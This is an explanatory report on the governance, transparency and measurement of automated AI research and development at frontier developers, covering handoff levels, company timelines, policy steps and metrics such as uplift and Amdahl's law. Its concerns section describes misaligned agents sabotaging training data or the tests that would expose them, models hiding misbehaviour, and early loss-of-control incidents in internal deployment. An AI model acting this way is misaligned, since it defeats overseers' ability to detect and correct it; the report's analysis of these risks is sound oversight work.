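# Governance and transparency for automated AI research and development

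## What automated AI research is and why its governance is debated

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do part or all of AI development, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already do much of their research this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that their current models help build the next ones. Supporters expect cheaper AI, faster science and better safety research. Critics, some of whom work at the same companies, fear that people will lose track of a process that moves faster every year. Governments have seen little of it, because most public information comes from what the companies choose to release.

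In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once someone built a machine smarter than any human. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes his prediction. Some participants saw the beginnings of such a feedback loop, of AI improving AI, in current practice, while others saw something more ordinary, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

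### The stages of AI research

AI research starts with choosing which questions to study, such as whether a training technique might improve a model or what causes some odd behaviour. Researchers have to rank these questions because compute (the processing power that experiments use) is scarce. Automating this stage means having a model propose, filter and rank them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases did so better than human experts.

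Designing an experiment means turning an idea into working code and suitable data. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little help, have made their clearest gains at this stage. An employee of a frontier developer told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. These environments are practice settings in which a model learns by trial and reward.

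Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run occupies many machines and can fail in obscure ways, so someone has to watch it and step in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, first published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging option and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two or three days.

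Analysing results completes the research cycle by suggesting new ideas. AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns across runs. They also grade other models' answers, which once required human judgement. According to Toner and colleagues, developers now use language models for this grading on a massive scale.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the process differently, into six phases, including separate ones for building code and communicating findings. Engineering has proved easier to automate than judgement. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose which goals to pursue.

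This unevenness gives developers a reason to automate further. If tasks reserved for people take up a tenth of the original research time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. Halving the human part raises that limit to twenty times. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that each further step towards full automation yields more speed than the last, so companies give up more and more speed by keeping people involved.

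### From assistance to self-improvement

The same AI model may serve as an assistant or as an autonomous researcher, depending on who sets the goal, checks the work and decides what happens next. A person does these things when the model is an assistant, while AI systems do all of them in full automation. Pistillo and colleagues call the transition "handoff" and consider it complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. A company whose staff still approve each large training run has therefore not completed the handoff, even if its agents could manage without them. Researchers describe the degree of automation with levels from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research work, and that no measured part ran fully autonomously.

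A successor is the next model a developer trains, especially one built with the current model's help. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and develop their own successors, which then do the same. Companies use the phrase inconsistently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has used it to describe how AI already helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, more cautiously told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents were making engineers much more productive but the systems were not getting better on their own.

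Most of this work depends on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer published by Apollo Research in April 2025, predicted that developers would first use their most capable systems internally, and that these internal systems would pose the highest risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer control an AI system and its effects. The first prediction has held up well. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. On the second, Pistillo and colleagues report that the first real incidents of limited loss of control occurred in 2026, and that all of them began in internal deployment. The reports that developers publish with a new model describe the model at release, but not how the company organises its research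 or how much of that research agents now run.

### Three concerns

One worry is that AI will speed up research into dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, more than it speeds up society's response. Safeguards take time to develop, and legislatures, courts and employers take years to adapt to a new technology. Unless they speed up too, dangerous capabilities will exist for longer without a matching defence. Chan and colleagues add that the order in which capabilities arrive matters as much as the speed, so society would gain if automation produced tools for predicting attacks before it produced the means of attack. They suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. For example, a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can look like one that has improved.

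Computer security offers a small preview. In the first weeks of a defensive project, one of Anthropic's models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reported that the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to patching them quickly enough. Acceleration may not continue, however. Compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workflows could limit it, and rapid progress might also push governments to act sooner.

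Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They are concerned about a gap between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, which automation can widen in two ways. Agents produce more code and make more decisions per hour, all of which may need review. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves also lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot an error. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Human reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic see well under a thousandth of what the agents do, and other AI systems usually select that sample for them.

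Pistillo and colleagues extend the argument to misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned agent working on the next model could tamper with the training data or sabotage the tests that would expose the problem. The more capable successor could then inherit the flaw and pass it on again. This cycle remains a projection, and it requires a misaligned agent to get past the developer's checks. That condition is less demanding than it sounds, because standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An agent could also do this kind of damage at today's pace, without an intelligence explosion.

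The remaining concern is that automation could concentrate power. Building a frontier model now takes many skilled people, who act as a check on their employer because they can object or leave. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed an open statement on pacing the frontier. A company that needed only a handful of researchers would face far less resistance of this kind, and very few people could end up making decisions about dangerous systems. Companies could also gain power relative to everyone else. Toner and colleagues warn of a widening gap between the best systems available to the public and those inside the companies, which would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about future staffing than on observed events, and there is less evidence for it than there is on oversight.

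### What acceleration could bring

One argument for automating AI research faster is that delay keeps people from benefiting from AI sooner. If automated research makes capable systems cheaper, more people can afford them, and any contributions AI makes to medicine and science arrive earlier. OpenAI also expects more capable and better aligned systems to help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

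Safety research could also speed up. An automated researcher can work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as readily as on anything else, and many copies can work at once. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which a group of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work, at a compute cost of about $18,000.

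The result is impressive, but Anthropic acknowledges its limits. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Much of safety research lacks a clear score, so the experiment shows what agents can do where success is easy to measure, but not how they would do in harder cases. OpenAI gives faster alignment work as one of its reasons for automating research, but says that it "cannot assume" progress in safety will keep pace with capabilities.

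Automation might improve oversight. Agents leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers could use the time saved on routine coding to check results, although Chan and colleagues note that they may use it to advance capabilities instead. AI reviewers can also catch what people miss. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

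### What the developers have announced

OpenAI has the most specific timetable. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, and that the company does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

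Anthropic has given no comparable company target. The date most often associated with it comes from a personal forecast by its co-founder Jack Clark. In May 2026, he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Clark meant a system that does this with no human involved, and he gave it a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, but they base this on Clark's forecast and on OpenAI's target for a supervised researcher, neither of which is a company's plan to remove people altogether.

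Google DeepMind has set no public date for an automated researcher. Hassabis said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". He has since become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with part of the recent progress of Google's Gemini models and their faster release schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports from the same interview that Google still aims to be first to artificial general intelligence and will not remove human supervision entirely.

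### The policy debate from 2024 to 2026

Policy proposals came slowly at first and then in quick succession. Pistillo and colleagues document most of the steps after 2024.

- March 2024: scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed a red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance.
- April 2025: Apollo Research published its primer on internal deployment.
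- September 2025: California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a federal bill on evaluating AI risks.
- December 2025: New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act.
- March 2026: Chan and colleagues proposed metrics for tracking automated AI research.
- June 2026: Anthropic published its account of self-improvement and, as Fortune (2026) reported, urged an industry-wide pause.
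- July 2026: members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both of which would create emergency powers over AI.
- August 2026: Representative George Whitesides announced a bipartisan bill to monitor self-improving AI systems.
- September 2026: OpenAI called for mandatory public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement.
- Early November 2026: METR, an independent evaluation organisation, published an assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.
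- Mid-November 2026: California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require developers to report automation levels.

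## Why research acceleration is hard to see from outside a developer

People outside a frontier developer cannot watch its research, so they judge its pace mainly from the models it releases. A released model shows only roughly what the developer could build some months earlier.

### What hides a change of pace

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a speedup can begin while outsiders are still testing the previous generation. A company far enough ahead might never close the gap between its internal and released models. In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra of METR pointed to a scenario in which the leading company sells products only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its strongest systems secret. Even assessors with good access can reach their conclusions late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated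 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Benchmarks also saturate: models score so close to the maximum that a much better one can hardly score higher. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at first looked no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were nearly saturated, and some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. Mythos later did much better than GPT-5.5 on harder tests. Tests of research ability have the same problem. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that these capabilities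 were also becoming harder to measure.

Even a clear upward bend in the scores has several possible causes. A company can produce the same bend without help from AI by buying more compute, hiring more researchers, collecting better data or finding a new technique. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the first reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR could rule out compute as the explanation for Anthropic's recent pace only with internal records that outsiders never see.

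Companies keep their algorithmic gains secret because rivals could copy them. An outsider who does not know which ideas improved a model cannot tell whether a person or an AI system came up with them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

Release dates are irregular. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the gap between consecutive record-setting models on Epoch AI's index ranged from 16 to 104 days. Claude Fable 5 set a record on 9 June 2026, and none of the 20 models that Epoch lists for the next two months beat it. A pause like this could mean that research has slowed, or only that companies have not released their newest work.

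Developers can also tune their models to the tests, which raises scores more than usefulness. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup fell when it added other companies' models to its analysis. METR gave as one possible explanation that Anthropic tunes its models less than others do, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In any case, benchmark scores may overstate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

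### How long a doubling could stay hidden

An invented example shows how these delays add up. Suppose an index of AI capability rises 15 points a year, and each model's score contains random noise of about 3 points. A company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one three months later. At month 0, the company's progress doubles to 30 points a year.

The model that the company finishes in month 3 is 7.5 points better than the one from month 0, which is 3.75 points more than the old trend would have given. Outsiders first test this model in month 6 and have little reason for alarm, because noise alone would produce an excess that large about one time in ten. The model finished in month 6 is 7.5 points above the old trend, two and a half times the noise. That is hard to dismiss, but outsiders do not see it until month 9. By then the company has made 18 months' worth of progress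 at the old pace.

A smaller speedup would take longer to notice. If the pace rose by half instead of doubling, the excess would reach 7.5 points only in the model finished in month 12, which the public would see in month 15.

The example's invented numbers are close to the real ones. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. For the next record-setting model in June 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction range ran from about three points below the trend to five points above it. The first model in the example would have fallen inside that range and the second outside it. The example makes the outsider's task easier by assuming regular releases and a steady, well-known earlier trend. It does not show what caused the change.

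### What outsiders can use

Public capability indices are the best available tools. They combine many benchmarks, so one saturated test does not decide the result, and they can eventually reveal a change of pace, though this may take a long time. Epoch AI's analysis of the April 2024 acceleration included a model released in November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the change. Epoch AI says the main limit on this kind of work is the shortage of benchmarks that can compare models across several years. It also warns that AI progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check.

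Release intervals are weaker evidence of acceleration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this felt like an acceleration, but a company can shorten the interval by releasing smaller improvements more often.

Job adverts might show a company hiring fewer junior engineers and more senior scientists. Toner and colleagues suggest that this shift could mean managers expect to automate the engineers' work soon. They also warn that the signal could come too late to be useful, because AI might sideline existing staff before hiring patterns change.

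Compute estimates can help test rival explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd infers that it was about five times larger. Price is a rough guide to size, since companies also set prices according to demand. Todd also suggests watching the rental price of AI chips, which should rise as AI workers become more valuable. That price had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Ordinary customers using more coding agents could also have caused this rise.

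A developer's staff see its research directly, but they may misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic's employees estimated on average that Mythos made them about four times as productive. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure at about 1.6. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Published statistics are also open to dispute. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

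Leaks could expose what a company wants to hide, but nobody can rely on them. Leaked material suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models, which helped outsiders guess its size but not the speed of the research behind it. Employees may also hesitate to speak, because Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower protections concern illegal conduct, and accelerating research is legal.

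### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview gave outsiders their first serious chance to look for acceleration in a single company's scores. Alongside the model, Anthropic published its own version of Epoch's index, using data from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places test difficulty and model ability on one scale. Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models, one before a chosen date and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

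The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the later line started. Anthropic got the low figure by starting it at Opus 4.5 and the high figure by starting it at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came only two months before Mythos, so that slope rested on a single jump. Mythos's score was also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely. The scores suggest that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but they don't support a precise estimate of how much.

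Anthropic accepted that the curve had bent upwards and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

- Staff who had worked on the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- Any help from AI must have come from earlier models, because Mythos had not yet contributed to a successor.
- By Anthropic's estimate, a fourfold gain in staff productivity would less than double the overall pace, since research also needs compute.
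- Early reports that Mythos had made major discoveries by itself shrank when the company looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic considered the details of the advances too sensitive to publish. It gave external reviewers more information.

Outsiders offered other explanations. Todd thought the most likely were chance, including the possibility that Anthropic was catching up after a slow period, and an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. Todd also considered two explanations that would imply continued acceleration. Mythos might have learned general skills that make long tasks much easier, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd doubted the last explanation because a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

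Claude Mythos's jump looked smaller when compared with other companies' models. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports that Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found no acceleration across the industry. On this reading, Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Estimates of how far Mythos was ahead of the trend in hacking alone also varied widely. Epoch AI estimated about seven months, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, while *How good is Mythos?*, by pointestimate, pooled a different set of tests and got a median of 0.75 months.

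Mythos scored almost six points above Anthropic's old trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, scored about one point above it. This fits a single large training run better than a general acceleration of research, but the score of a weaker model released so soon afterwards is not enough evidence to be sure.

METR's assessment in November tentatively credited AI with most of Anthropic's current speedup but gave other factors a larger role in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist replied that Anthropic's scores had started rising faster in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024, and that each company's pace had roughly doubled once. Anthropic might therefore have gained from large-scale training in reasoning, but later than OpenAI. Outsiders had detected the acceleration from public scores, but seven months after Mythos they still could not identify its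 cause from those scores.

### Why more evidence may not settle the dispute

Experts also disagree about what any evidence would mean. The closed Georgetown workshop in July 2025 brought together people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views broadly expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues, who describe four possible paths for automation, found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently.

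- AI does a growing share of the research and its gains compound, so a 20% boost eventually becomes a thousandfold one.
- AI does a growing share, but further improvements demand so much more compute and effort that capabilities level off.
- AI takes over coding and experiments but not all other essential work, so Amdahl's law limits the overall pace.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so research may move very fast while humans remain central to it.

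Participants also disagreed about how automated research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought an AI system able to do AI research would also succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need costly data and slow trial and error in each new field, which would give governments time to respond.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would resolve the main disagreement in advance, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could call this a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. Rapid automation is just as ambiguous, since it may lead to full automation or only to the next obstacle.

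The participants still wanted better evidence. They judged three indicators especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace at which training techniques improve, and researchers' own impressions. They also prioritized evidence on messy tasks with unclear goals, learning on the job, and the size and difficulty of the work companies delegate to AI. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy, which they expected AI to automate last. Tests of these skills might therefore give a clear warning only shortly before full automation.

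Cotra's list of indicators, which Mogensen and Stockton set out, focuses on what happens inside companies. She wants developers to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. In the invented example above, this would reveal the doubling at month 6 instead of month 9. She would also track the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, because people may still check all of a company's code even when AI writes most of it. Another indicator is how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give to AI.

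Cotra also wants more randomised trials, which compare people working with and without AI. METR's first trial, in 2025, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A later one suggested that AI sped them up, but its method had problems. Finally, she recommends a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks between 100 and 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters what AI will do over the next six months, one year and five years. Forecasters who commit to predictions in advance would find it harder to explain away the results.

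## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Determining whether AI has changed the pace of a company's research requires measurements from inside the company. The fullest list is the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026. They draw on experiments on AI systems, staff surveys, records of daily work, and company-wide figures such as headcount and spending. Eight measure how fast research moves and how much of it AI does, and the other six mainly measure how well people oversee it.

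None of the eight measures the research speedup directly. Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together, because a flaw in one may not affect another. Readers also have to distinguish between two quantities that company announcements often conflate.

### Why uplift is not research speedup

Uplift is the gain in a worker's output from using AI. Research speedup is the pace of AI progress divided by its pace in a stated earlier period. A programmer who writes code in an eighth of the usual time has an eightfold uplift on that task, but the next model takes an eighth of the time to develop only if every other step speeds up as much. Faster coding does not by itself shorten training runs, meetings or the time spent deciding what to try next.

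Amdahl's law expresses this limit as a formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. Suppose coding is half the work and becomes 8 times faster. Coding then takes a sixteenth of the original total time, so the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the original time and goes 1.78 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the whole job would still go only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

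The overall speedup depends heavily on p, the share of the work that AI accelerates, which outsiders usually have to guess. If AI makes coding eight times faster, research as a whole goes 1.36 times faster when coding is 30% of the work and 3.33 times faster when it is 80%. Close to full automation, small changes in p have a very large effect on the overall speedup, but Chan and colleagues warn that most of their metrics could miss such changes. Research might be almost fully automated and still be held up by one human task, such as setting its direction. Automating that task would barely move the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically.

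Amdahl's law doesn't account for how people change their work when part of it becomes much faster. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Counting the fixes as four years saved would therefore greatly exaggerate the uplift, though they were useful and should count for something. Researchers who can shift their effort to tasks that AI has sped up may gain more than Amdahl's law predicts.

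It also leaves out compute. Faster researchers can propose more experiments, but they share the same chips. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's compute also grew considerably over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

### Tests of research ability

Research benchmarks measure how well AI systems do tasks taken from AI research, such as fixing software, running experiments or reproducing a published result. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model has to reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Benchmarks can give early warning because they show which tasks AI could do before companies delegate those tasks to it. Separate scores for safety and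 capabilities tasks could also show which kind of research would benefit more from AI.

Benchmarks of AI research ability mislead because real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than benchmark tasks. Some test questions also leak into training data, and a model's score can change with the software tools it is given. High scores therefore suggest that automation is getting closer, but they don't show how far away it is.

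Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

An experiment that METR (2026) described in July produced more modest results. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then tested agents on the same task and calculated their "expenditure horizon", a measure in dollars of how far agents can compete with paid human effort on the same problem. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the agents' horizon at between zero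 and $3,000. These runs were preliminary. The agents may have gained so little because contestants had probably already found the easy improvements. A frontier developer's training code probably resembles the contest more than Anthropic's exercise, since the developer's engineers have also worked on it for years.

Anthropic also tested how well various Claude models judge what to try next, using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It favoured Opus 4.5 over the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because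 Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

Benchmarks mostly test AI systems working alone. Chan and colleagues also want trials that give the same research tasks to people, to AI systems, and to people and AI systems working together. If the AI systems working alone do best, the tasks may be ready for automation. If the mixed teams do best, people still contribute something, but what they contribute depends on the rules of the trial. For example, a trial can show whether human checking helps only if the people in the mixed teams check the AI system's work rather than do separate tasks.

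Trials with human researchers can give the best evidence of AI's causal effect, but they are expensive because the participants have to be skilled. Participants also differ from one trial to the next, which makes results hard to compare over time. The choice of tasks can also decide the outcome, because long, ambiguous problems favour teams of humans and AI, while well-defined problems that split into many parts favour AI alone.

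### What staff report and how they spend their time

Surveys are much cheaper. A company can ask its researchers how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves them, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. By repeating the same questions over time, the company could follow the trend and compare its safety teams with its capabilities teams.

People judge their own speed badly. In METR's first randomised trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Chan and colleagues point out that people can report larger gains when a tool is new and smaller ones once they are used to it. Surveys may also miss the tasks that AI has automated most completely, because researchers may not report a gain on work they no longer consider part of their job.

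Records of how researchers spend their time rely less on opinion. Software would classify what appears on a researcher's screen as, for example, debugging, designing an experiment, instructing an agent or reviewing its output. A shift from doing research to directing and reviewing agents would be strong evidence of automation. Records from before a new tool arrived would also provide the value of p in Amdahl's law, which is the share of time spent on tasks the tool speeds up.

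Hours worked are still a poor measure of results. A change in company priorities can alter how people spend their time without any change in automation. Time-tracking software also wouldn't record a researcher thinking about a problem on a walk, or show that an hour of reviewing an agent's code took more effort than an hour of writing it. Employees may reasonably object to the monitoring.

### Efficiency, headcount and spending

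Compute efficiency comes closer than the other metrics to measuring progress itself. A company records how much less compute it needs each year to reach a fixed score, with half as much counting as a twofold improvement. If AI is finding better algorithms or producing better data, efficiency should show large, sustained gains.

But greater scale can produce some of the same gains. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company may therefore gain more efficiency from an idea it already had just by training bigger models. Efficiency can also improve without raising the best achievable score.

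OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published another measure of progress, the pretraining loss of their models. It measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, it could miss much of an acceleration like the one in April 2024, which according to Epoch AI roughly coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

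Headcount might fall if a few researchers with AI could do the work of many. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and seniority, excluding product, marketing and legal staff, and would also track how much their performance varies. Growing variation could mean that AI helps its best users far more than others. Performance is hard to measure, so companies might use salaries or compute budgets as proxies. At OpenAI in August 2026, the researcher at the 90th percentile used agents roughly twelve times as much as the median researcher, though heavier use doesn't necessarily mean better work.

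The number of researchers could also mislead in the opposite direction. As long as research needs people for some tasks, AI makes each researcher more valuable, so a company may hire more of them until shortly before full automation. Hiring also depends on funding and the labour market.

How a company divides its compute can also be a sign of automation. Companies would report how much they use for training, experiments, serving customers and running models for their own staff. If staff use grew faster than customer use, automation would be a more likely explanation than general business growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures it offers to the public. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it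 uses them.

Compute allocations change for many reasons, though. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the processor allocation for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Someone who saw only the change in allocation might have mistaken it for a change in research strategy.

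The last of the eight metrics, capital share, is simple accounting:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100

The capital share of spending should rise as machines replace labour, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If the price of compute rose by 30% and the company bought the same amount, it would spend $10.4 billion on compute and the share would rise to 84% without any extra automation. Larger training runs or wasted compute would also raise the share.

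### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

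The company also reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A task counted as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. Claude judged the results itself, and the rate could have changed partly because staff gave it different kinds of work.

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was a fourfold uplift. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

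Anthropic used an earlier survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It criticised the survey's sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

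OpenAI's September 2026 report stated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day, including agents working in parallel and those started by other agents. OpenAI also defines researchers broadly, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

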